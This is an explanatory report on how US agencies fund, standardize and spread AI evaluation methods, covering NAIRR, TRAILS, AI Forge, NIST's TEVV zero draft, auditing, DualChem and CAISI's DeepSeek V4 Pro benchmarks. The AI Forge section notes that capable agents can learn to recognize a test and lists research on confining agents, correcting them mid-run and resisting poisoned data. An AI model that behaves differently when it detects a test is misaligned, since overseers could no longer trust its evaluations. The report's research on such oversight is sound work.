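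The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a lasting program. It awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The money is for coordination, a national portal and help for users. Companies, federal agencies and academic centers provide the computing.

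NAIRR's goals include advancing AI interpretability, security and trust. But it serves researchers in many fields, and its total of 800 projects is weak evidence of how much it has helped evaluation, because a team using AI to study fusion counts the same as a team checking a benchmark. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed a study that could be a better source. The study was to examine the pilot's lessons or early results in one of three areas, which were trustworthy AI, human health, and environment and infrastructure. Only the first would reveal much about evaluation.

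### TRAILS

NSF also funds AI institutes, which bring together researchers from several universities around a theme. In May 2023 it announced $140 million for seven of them. One, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, received $20 million, partly from NIST. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the ability to measure AI systems' trustworthiness and their effects on people was limited. NIST planned to work with the institute on measures, benchmarks, test beds and certification methods.

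The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a team of computer scientists, social scientists, legal scholars and educators who would also work with communities that AI affects. That is a sensible team for measuring contested concepts such as fairness.

In August 2026 TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects, in grants of $40,000 to $160,000. One project aims to measure how people express trust in AI. A good measure could help an employer such as the benefits agency, whose caseworkers might say they distrust a model but still accept its answers without checking them.

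The newer institutes that Stone announced will work on basic AI research and on AI for health, education, chemistry and materials science. Evaluation will probably be a smaller part of what they do.

### From a grant to a test in use

The best evidence of NSF's influence would be a grant that led to a benchmark or tool that NIST, a company or a standards body then used. TRAILS is most visibly connected to such work through its faculty. Two of them, Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang, are developing benchmarks for the robustness and accuracy of language models with a colleague at New York University, but TRAILS reports that the $1.8 million for this work came from DARPA. Belonging to the institute may have helped Feizi and Huang win the funding, but the benchmarks are not a product of the NSF award. NIST's contribution to TRAILS is a reason to expect NIST to use the institute's results, but it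 doesn't show that NIST has done so.

These connections do not form a complete path from an NSF award to a test in use. They are also weak evidence that NSF-funded tests go unused, because a company can download a public benchmark without learning who paid for it. NSF could make it easier to find out whether the tests are used by asking grant holders to report who has adopted them.

### AI Forge

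NSF is most directly involved in evaluation through AI Forge, a research program it introduced with DARPA in June 2026. The Action Plan had recommended such a program. DARPA leads AI Forge, NSF co-leads it, and CAISI collaborates closely with both. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program's founding report, argues that national security needs research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff.

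The report draws on a January 2026 workshop where eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. It names 15 research problems under three headings. *Interpretability* means making a system's behavior understandable to people, *control* means getting it to reliably do what people intend, and *adversarial robustness* means keeping it working under deliberate attack.

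| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's decisions | Build models that recognize their limits and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Record where every part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who learn from each attempt |
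| Automate accurate explanations | Confine agents to secure environments | Protect groups of agents when some are compromised |
| Follow an agent's plans, tool use and memory | Correct an agent while it is running | Secure systems that keep learning from new data |
| Evaluate AI for scientific discovery | Predict an agent's real performance from tests | Measure robustness credibly |

The bottom row is about evaluation. DARPA argues that the main difficulty in evaluating agents is that results on today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict real-world performance, and that capable agents can learn to recognize a test. It sees writing hard tasks as a lesser difficulty. Its claim about prediction may be too sweeping if applied to all benchmarks, since the ADeLe Team forecast models' success on unfamiliar questions fairly well. But an agent that acts over hours in changing conditions is much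 harder to predict than a model answering a question.

DARPA wants testers to interfere with an agent's surroundings instead of only watching it work. Suppose a data feed fails on one mission in 100, and the agent makes a dangerous mistake on 10% of those missions but is otherwise safe. It would make the mistake on one mission in 1,000 overall, so testers who watched ordinary missions would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they cut the feed every time, they would need 29. But they would have to think of cutting the feed, so this kind of testing can miss problems that testers don't anticipate.

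The problem about scientific discovery is how to evaluate an AI system that knows more than the people judging it. A computer can check a proof, but a hypothesis about a new material might take years to test, and experts may disagree about the evidence in the meantime. DARPA proposes combining expert opinion with AI graders and testing whether those graders are reliable. It also wants each result to come with a record of the evidence that other scientists can follow. But if a system knows more than the experts, their agreement with an AI grader is weaker evidence that the grader is right.

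Research on adversarial robustness would aim to produce results that an official can rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. Researchers would classify attacks, agree on measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and turn red-team findings into tests that others can repeat. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* already classifies known attacks, so the measures and repeatable tests would be more useful.

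### How AI Forge chooses its projects

On June 1 DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, gave universities three weeks to describe their research abilities. Each university could reply once, and only if it was willing to share any intellectual property from the work. Nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page.

The request described university-led projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year. The limit in the first round was $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. GovSignals runs the program's online platform, and Riverside Research administers the competition. The budget covers salaries, travel and overhead. Researchers separately estimate the cloud computing and model access they need.

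A university may submit one five-page abstract per round, addressing one of the problems. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, who have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, which may exclude some good evaluation researchers, although other foreign nationals can join a team with approval. Teams are expected to release what they make under permissive open-source licenses.

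In late August, the site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. No awards appear to be public yet. The program has revised its agenda for the second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems, including two under a new heading, AI assurance. One is verifying scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, and the other is maintaining a defensible case for trusting a system as conditions change. Measuring robustness is no longer a separate problem, though it may be part of another. AI Forge now gives evaluation more prominence, but it doesn't seem to have produced any evaluation methods yet.

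### Are universities independent enough, and fast enough?

The case for funding universities is that they can criticize products they don't sell and work on problems that companies have little reason to solve. Princeton University's study of agents is a good example of such criticism, since few developers would want to publicize its findings on reliability. The housing and lending benchmarks that the civil-rights groups asked NIST for would be an example of work that companies have little reason to do. AI Forge is unlikely to take them on, because its problems come from companies and national security agencies, but they would suit an institute such as TRAILS.

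Public funding doesn't guarantee independence, though. In AI Forge, AI companies sit on an advisory board that helps choose the problems and projects, according to *Frontier AI for National Security*, slides by the program's manager, Marge (2026). The companies also provide computing and credits for using their models. DARPA tells them that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A researcher who needs more credits next year might hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company supplying them.

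The arrangement has some protections, since NSF and DARPA lead the council that makes the final choice and open-source licenses let outsiders inspect the tools. Companies also know things about their models that help researchers design better tests. The arrangement seems reasonable for developing methods, but a verdict on one company's model would be more convincing from someone who didn't depend on that company for access.

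Whether universities do longer-term work depends on the grant. TRAILS was still starting projects in its fourth year, whereas an AI Forge team has only 12 months. NSF plans to revisit the list of problems every six months to keep up with the technology. This could make it hard for a university to build a research group around any one problem.

The main objection to relying on universities is that they may test old systems. If a researcher proposes in February to test a model and receives the money in September, the developer may have replaced the model by then. Universities also have much less computing than AI companies, according to Marge's slides. But grants are only one cause of the delay. Newer models also soon overtook the ones in trials by METR and Active Site, which are not universities.

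How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. A measurement of one model's ability loses much of its value when a better model comes out, but a method can remain useful for decades. Statisticians still use the Rasch model from 1960, and Voorhees and colleagues found that a search collection from 1999 could still be used to rank modern neural systems. An academic with last year's model can find out whether a benchmark fails to separate reasoning from knowledge, or how many attempts each question needs. Older models are less useful for developing methods to deal with abilities that only the newest models have. For example, a researcher can't learn much about testing agents that recognize tests by studying a model that never recognizes them.

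Access through NAIRR and AI Forge should help with those exceptions if companies include their latest models. Even so, NSF is probably better suited to funding new methods than to tracking what each new model can do. CAISI can do that tracking sooner because it has early access to models.

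## How does an evaluation method become a standard?

A university team might use an NSF grant to develop a better method for testing whether caseworkers notice an AI system's mistakes. Publishing the method lets anyone use it but doesn't require anyone to. The method would gain some authority if NIST recommended it, more if a standards body adopted it, and most if a law required it.

| Type of document | Who decides what it contains | Authority | Example |
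|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Its authors | Only the strength of its evidence | Miller's guide to error bars |
| NIST guidance | NIST, usually after public comment | Voluntary | The draft AI 800-2 on running benchmarks |
| Consensus standard | The members of a standards body | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organization |
| Legal requirement | A legislature or regulator | Binding on whoever it covers | Federal testing rules for health software |

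Ideas can move down this table. For example, NIST notes that some standards explicitly refer to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. But a method doesn't become more accurate as it gains authority, since a committee can agree on a bad test.

### The law that favors consensus standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would conflict with other law or be impractical. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, already had this policy. OMB's *Circular A-119* (1998) explains that Congress passed section 12(d) of the act to put the policy into law. OMB's *Circular A-119* (2020) adds that agencies should take part in standards bodies so that the government can use the resulting standards.

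The law's main check on agencies is public reporting. The Commerce Department has reported to OMB each year since 1997 on where agencies used a "government-unique" standard instead of a consensus one. The October 2025 report is NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*.

The act doesn't bind companies or state bodies, so the state benefits agency could ignore it. Even a federal agency has to use a consensus standard only if one meets its needs. If an agency needs to test whether a chatbot reveals personal data, and the only available standard explains how to plan tests in general, the agency could reasonably write its own test. The act will therefore matter more for AI evaluation once consensus standards include specific methods, but NIST has chosen to keep its first attempt general.

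### Following one draft

NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts pilot in March 2025. NIST says people repeatedly told it that they needed AI standards quickly and that a wider range of experts should help write them. These aims conflict because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. In the pilot, NIST gathers comments from anyone who wants to contribute, turns them into a nearly complete text (the *zero draft*), and gives that to a standards body as a proposal. NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

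The TEVV outline came out in July 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines testing as evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. By that definition, a session in which experts improvise attacks on a chatbot is an evaluation but probably not a test.

The planned standard would explain how an organization should set objectives, choose methods and report results. NIST warns against defining an objective too narrowly. For example, a company that checks only the model to find out whether a whole system is secure will miss weaknesses in the surrounding servers and software. NIST also wants reports to state what the evaluators couldn't measure and how long the results are likely to hold. It accepts that some heavily debated qualities, such as ethical behavior, may never be fully testable.

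Specific methods would go in an appendix, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast to prescribe them. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's slides from March 2026, which list TEVV methods and metrics as urgently needed and ready for standardization. The slides may refer to older kinds of AI. The outline describes methods for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, as relatively mature, and the international committee SC 42 already has a project on metrics for systems that sort items into categories.

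The draft still has a long way to go:

1. NIST publishes a full draft, takes comments and revises it.
2. NIST submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42.
3. If INCITS/AI agrees, it proposes the draft to SC 42 as a new project.
4. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members revise the text and vote on it through their usual stages.

NIST has not finished the first step. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide deck for a 2026 standards summit, describes NIST as still drafting the text. The project page, last updated on July 30, 2026, links only to the outline, and no full TEVV draft appears to have come out since. The other topic, documentation, has moved faster. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) appeared in September 2025, two months after the TEVV outline, and ANSI's *NIST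 Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported a full draft in July 2026.

The later steps can take years. When ANSI proposed a different AI project to SC 42 in June 2024, members had almost three months to vote on it, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024). SC 42 registered an overview of AI testing as a project in February 2022, but the overview didn't reach a committee ballot until December 2024, according to an ISO/IEC catalog entry. At that pace, a TEVV draft that NIST submitted in mid-2027 would reach a committee ballot in about mid-2030. Starting with a nearly complete text is meant to shorten the process, but neither zero draft has got far enough to show whether it does.

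After the handover, NIST doesn't plan to maintain the document and expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national delegation. That is true of its formal powers but probably understates its influence. NIST writes the first full text, which determines what others debate, and it also coordinates the federal agencies that take part in AI standards work. Still, NIST couldn't stop SC 42 from completely changing the draft or rejecting it.

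### What the NIST AI Consortium adds

NIST takes advice on the zero drafts by email, at listening sessions that other organizations host, through a working group of federal agencies, and from the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium is a standing group of more than 290 organizations that NIST can consult before a formal committee gets involved. This is useful because many people who know how AI systems fail in practice have never sat on a standards committee. NIST has already consulted the consortium for its report on monitoring.

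The consortium doesn't vote on standards, and its agreement wouldn't make a document a standard in ISO's sense. NIST describes the zero drafts as ultimately its own proposals, so it can reject the consortium's advice. The effect of that advice on the TEVV draft will be easier to judge once there is a text to compare with the outline.

### Who checks that anyone follows a standard?

Checking whether a product meets a published standard is called *conformity assessment*. A company can assess its own product or pay a laboratory to do it. *Accreditation* is meant to give customers a reason to trust the laboratory. NIST (2010) defines it as recognition that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests or calibrations.

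NIST accredits laboratories through the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). According to NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, NVLAP sets up a program for a new field when people ask for one and can show a need. Each program covers specific test standards and methods.

Federal rules, for example, set criteria for health software and requirements for testing it, and NVLAP accredits laboratories to do the tests. When the rules change, an accredited laboratory that wants to update the list of tests it is approved for must declare in writing that it complies with the new requirements, according to NIST.

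AI evaluation has no comparable chain yet. NIST's planned TEVV standard would be too general to support much laboratory accreditation by itself, because an assessor needs to watch the laboratory carry out a specific procedure. SC 42's series on AI testing, which includes two parts on red teaming, might provide some procedures. The committee is also working on conformity assessment schemes for AI. But accreditation would show only that a laboratory runs a test competently, and a laboratory could run the bias benchmark BBQ correctly and still learn little about bias.

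Accreditation also doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent laboratories. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits so that developers couldn't choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The memo bases its proposal on financial auditing, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books.

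NIST's center for testing advanced AI evaluates some models before release, though only with the developer's agreement, so Garcia and Siegel Singh go too far when they argue that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests by developers or by vendors that developers choose. They are more convincing about the choice of auditors, since an auditor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to go easy on it, even if nobody asks. The weakness of their plan is that it is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out.

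Another approach is to set conditions for auditors and leave the choice to companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give outside evaluators access to their systems and practices. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. They couldn't belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on what they find. These conditions would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator could still worry about losing its access the following year.

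Developers are starting to hire auditors before evaluation standards are settled. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to bring in external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for standards on controlling their models. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors under an earlier version of this White House deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. If each auditor uses its own criteria, a customer won't be able to tell whether two companies that passed their audits met the same requirements.

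Audits could make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company might use a favorable report on a narrow set of risks to deflect questions about the others.

### Is it too early for standards?

The argument for setting standards early is that people already buy, audit and regulate AI systems, and they often use the same words for different things. If a vendor says it has "validated" its product, a customer may think the vendor tested it for the customer's purpose, when the vendor only checked it against a specification. Shared definitions would prevent some of these mistakes with little effort. A shared way to report results would also let a small company write one report for all its customers instead of one for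 each.

A committee could make a weak method hard to replace by standardizing it. GPQA-Diamond, which NIST used as an example in February 2026, was saturated by September. A standard that required the benchmark would have been out of date before SC 42 could finish voting on it. Developers would also have had a reason to keep improving their scores on the benchmark, and replacing it would have required another round of consensus.

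Commenters on the TEVV outline disagreed on some points, but nearly all liked the decision to write a general framework. TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, praised NIST for not mandating particular methods. The US Chamber of Commerce likewise supported voluntary, industry-led standards in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025).

Both groups then asked for red teaming to be moved from the appendix into the main text, and for added guidance on agents, monitoring after release, and checks on where models and data come from. They also asked for a common scale for how severe a flaw is. TechNet suggested adapting the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The two letters carry the same date, and all eight of the Chamber's requests also appear in TechNet's letter, some in similar words, so the letters are probably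 better read as one industry position than as two independent ones.

TechNet's most ambitious request is for a library of mathematically defined metrics for risks such as unfairness and lack of robustness. It argues, reasonably, that telling a developer to make a model "robust" is not enough without saying how to measure robustness. Organizations would pick the metrics that suited them rather than having to use them all.

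Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were more concerned with whether the measurements would be meaningful. They asked NIST to add a section on measurement science, covering construct validity and whether repeating a test gives the same result. They also asked for advice on how to find contamination, when to retire a benchmark that has become too easy, and how to check AI models that grade other models. They wanted NIST to try out the framework with working evaluators before finalizing it.

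As evidence of contamination, Hugging Face cites analyses that found about 3% of benchmark questions in public sources and a 15% drop in performance without this leak. The 15% drop presumably applies only to the leaked questions, because fixing a leak of 3% of the questions could lower the total score by at most 3 percentage points.

These requests are compatible, but the order matters. If NIST put TechNet's library into a standard before doing the checks Hugging Face wants, it would give official standing to metrics that may not measure what their names suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. A vendor could also choose whichever fairness metric made its product look best. NIST could instead keep the library outside the standard, perhaps in its online Metrology Center, where it can remove a bad metric without waiting for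 an international vote.

A trial run would also take little effort compared with years of committee work. NIST could ask five organizations to evaluate the same system using the draft, then check whether their reports are comparable. Hugging Face suggests its own platform as one place for such trials, which would benefit the company, but the idea doesn't depend on who hosts them.

NIST seems right to start with terms and a general framework, but it could safely be stricter about reporting. Evaluators can agree to publish the prompt, the number of attempts and the margin of error even if they disagree about what reasoning is. Those requirements would still be useful when benchmarks change.

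### How would anyone know that a standard worked?

A committee can spend years on a standard that few people use. NIST commissioned Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, to write a report on how to find out whether people use a standard. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found very little earlier research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. She thinks one reason is that people often treat producing the standard as the goal.

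Lane proposes borrowing a method from the evaluation of social programs. Before the work starts, the people involved write down the steps by which they expect it to lead to a benefit and decide what to measure at each one. The table applies her steps to the TEVV standard, with example measurements.

| Step | What it means for the TEVV standard | What someone could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, public comments | How many contributors there were, and from which fields |
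| Activities | Drafting, revising and voting | How long each stage took |
| Outputs | A published standard | Whether and when SC 42 published it |
| Outcomes | Organizations use it | The share of evaluation reports that follow it |
| Goals | Justified trust, faster innovation, lower costs | How often buyers choose systems that later fail |

The standards body controls only the first three rows. Whether the standard does any good depends on adoption, which is hard to observe. Lane suggests counting downloads, purchases and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether published documents follow the standard. Checking documents is probably the best method, since people can download a standard and never apply it. If adoption is low because people haven't heard of the standard, better publicity would help, but it wouldn't if the standard is too complicated or arrived too late.

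The harder problem is estimating the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the standard. Lane recommends comparing the changes among companies that adopt the standard with the changes among those that don't. Suppose that adopters of the TEVV standard go from reporting 20% of their basic test settings to reporting 60%, while other companies go from 10% to 30% over the same period, perhaps because customers have started asking for more detail. The adopters improve by 40 points and the others by 20, so the estimated effect is 20 points. Crediting the standard with all 40 points would ignore the improvement among companies that didn't adopt it. Comparing only the final figures would give 30 points, which includes the 10 points by which the adopters were already ahead.

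That estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the standard. Companies choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may have been planning to improve anyway. The standard may also change what the other companies do. If they copy the adopters' reports, for example, the comparison would understate the standard's effect. Lane adds that it may be better to compare the standard with a different one than with none. For the TEVV draft, that could be SC 42's existing work on AI testing or NIST's own TEVV-Athlon framework.

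Better reporting is also only a step toward the goals in the last row. To find out whether the standard led to better decisions, researchers would have to track how buyers used the reports and how the systems performed afterwards. Many AI products draw on several standards, so it would be hard to tell which one had helped.

This is a more demanding test than the one RTI applied to TREC, whose users estimated its value themselves. Lane says that nobody has yet applied the approach to AI standards, or to standards more generally, and she offers it as a starting point for discussion. Randomized trials would be expensive, but studies using existing data can be fairly cheap. For scale, she mentions that a federal task force recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of the National AI Research Resource. The task force proposed a total budget of $2.6 billion over six years, so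 evaluation would take up a little over 1% of it.

Lane advises collecting data before a standard comes out, and NIST still has time to do so for TEVV. Some of this data already exists, since Reuel and colleagues counted missing test settings and Bean and colleagues counted the benchmark papers that report uncertainty. Researchers could repeat both counts a few years after SC 42 publishes a standard, provided they also record which evaluators adopted it.

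## How do evaluation methods reach companies and agencies?

Evaluation methods consist mostly of definitions, questions, code and advice, which anyone can copy once they are public. There is rarely much to license, unlike with a new sensor, which a federal laboratory can patent and license to a manufacturer. Licensing is the familiar form of *technology transfer*, the movement of publicly funded research into use, and the royalties give a rough idea of how widely people use an invention. A copied evaluation method may also be of little use by itself, because a company that downloads NIST's draft on benchmarks still needs suitable questions, access to the models and someone who can tell a real difference from a chance one.

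NIST therefore relies on other routes. It does research with outside partners, gives away software, publishes guidance, advises agencies that buy AI, and tests models itself.

### Who owns the results of joint research?

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Congress authorized these agreements in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and inventions, but only the partner can contribute money.

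Each side usually owns what its own employees invent. The partner can also get an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to inventions by the laboratory's employees. The government normally keeps the right to use all the inventions for free. These rules suit devices better than benchmarks, because a benchmark is mainly text and code, for which copyright matters more than patents. US copyright law doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so if a company and NIST write test questions together, their agreement has to settle who controls the questions.

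The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that the partner shares with it. It can also withhold, for up to five years, results of the joint work that would count as trade secrets if they had come from the partner. This is useful when a test's questions need to stay out of training data, but it can also keep outsiders from checking the test.

### Running a test on data the evaluator can't see

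In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for computing across organizations. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two organizations will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, using OpenMined's PySyft among other tools.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model handles the benefits agency's real case files, which contain applicants' incomes and medical details. With PySyft, the process would go roughly like this:

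1. The agency puts the files on a server that it controls. It gives the researcher a set of fake files in the same format.
2. The researcher writes the evaluation code and tries it out on the fake files.
3. The researcher sends the code to the agency and asks to run it on the real ones.
4. The agency's staff read the code to make sure that it returns only what the researcher asked for, such as an overall score.
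5. The agency runs the code on its own server, where the model answers questions about the real files.
6. The agency checks the result and releases it to the researcher.

Step 5 requires a copy of the model, which its developer may refuse to hand over. In that case, the agency and the developer could use a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both would check which program the enclave was running before sending it the encrypted files and model.

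The results can still leak private information. If one approved request shows that 12 of 100 applicants have a disability, and a second shows 11 when one person is left out, the researcher learns that this person has a disability. The agency can limit the number of requests or add a little random noise to each answer, though the noise makes the answers less precise.

Debugging is also harder when researchers can't see the files. In the earlier example, the evaluator found the out-of-date manual by reading the model's wrong answers. A researcher without that access would have to rely on the agency's staff to notice such a problem. As of early December, NIST's news list for the center included no results from the OpenMined agreement.

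### DualChem

CAISSI and the data company Scale AI signed an agreement in February 2025 that led to DualChem, a benchmark Scale released on October 28, 2026. They divided the work by expertise. Scale had experience in building tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring specialists together, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject.

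Chemistry experts wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are *dual-use*, meaning the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone who wants to cause harm. Many older safety benchmarks use openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognize.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best models about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. The announcement doesn't include the number of participants or a margin of error. The result is also weak evidence about people with no training in chemistry, who may not be able to use a model's answers as well.

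Models often identified a question as possibly dual-use and then answered it anyway. This can be reasonable, since most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question probably have a good reason, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, refusals didn't seem to depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find them. The models' ratings of how serious each case was also agreed only weakly with those of experts. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that identifies a risk will respond to it appropriately.

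Scale has not released DualChem's questions, so outsiders can't check them, and it has a commercial interest in the method's success. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. He presented DualChem as a tool for agencies assessing AI risk, but no agency appears to have publicly reported using its results in a decision.

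### Free software and free advice

NIST released Dioptra, a free and open-source test platform, in July 2024. NIST said developers and users could use it to measure how certain attacks reduce an AI system's performance. For example, a tester might run an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then on the same photographs with small changes meant to fool it. If accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, a buyer would know not to rely on the 95% figure where someone might attack the system.

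There is little public evidence that companies or agencies use Dioptra. NIST describes what it could do for them but doesn't name any users.

CAISI is a well-documented user of Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute. In its 2026 reports on Chinese models, the center states that it ran its agent tests with Inspect and gives the settings. Inspect and NIST's Dioptra software do different jobs, so this doesn't suggest that CAISI rejected Dioptra. It would help to have the same kind of evidence of Dioptra's use: a named user, a particular test and a published result.

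The use of guidance is easier to trace because writers cite it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how much a model adds to what an attacker can already do. It compares this with the approach in NIST's guidelines on misuse. The citation shows that policy analysts read the guidelines, but not whether a developer changed a test because of them.

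### Buying AI for federal employees

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other federal agencies, so it can spread an evaluation method faster than a publication can. It runs USAi, a platform that gives federal employees access to AI models. In March 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to work together on testing those models.

Under the agreement, CAISI would supply tools and help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret them, and test models in real federal work, according to GSA. The two would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. One shared test could save dozens of agencies from each running its own, though agencies would still need some tests tailored to their work.

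The agreement doesn't seem to have produced anything public yet. By early December, NIST's news list for the center included the announcement but no guidelines, checklists or test results from the partnership. GSA may be using CAISI's methods internally. In October it was turning USAi into a paid service, and an official said GSA would handle acquisition and testing for agencies, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). Since agencies would be paying partly for testing, they have good reason to ask what the tests are.

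GSA can also put requirements in its contracts. Following NIST's advice is voluntary, but a vendor that won't accept the buyer's terms loses the sale. GSA has been revising a clause for AI purchases, and companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to it in August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the clause's "unbiased AI principles" among their concerns.

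A requirement that an AI system be unbiased means little until the buyer and vendor agree on how to test for bias. A vendor might cite a good score on BBQ as proof, even though that benchmark is a weak measure of bias. CAISI's help with choosing benchmarks would be valuable.

### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind?

CAISI spreads methods through its own tests, which other evaluators can see and copy. Its most detailed public reports are on Chinese open-weight models, and it published two of these reports in 2026.

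In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with three American models.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
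| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Estimated ability (95% interval) | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

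The center hosted DeepSeek on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure a faulty setup wasn't lowering the model's performance. On each benchmark, it gave every agent the same software and token budget.

The last row of the table comes from the Rasch model, which CAISSI fitted to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high:

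$$10^{(1260-800)/400} \approx 14$$

If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, the statistical model gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is less certain, because the margin of error on the difference is about 54 points if the errors are independent.

The main conclusion was that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The two estimates differ mostly because they are based on different benchmarks. V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 on the science questions and ahead of it on all three mathematics tests. It did much worse on the cyber tasks, on abstract reasoning and on PortBench, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language.

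ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are not public, so contamination might explain why DeepSeek scored better on other benchmarks. But contamination can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public. DeepSeek may have been weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

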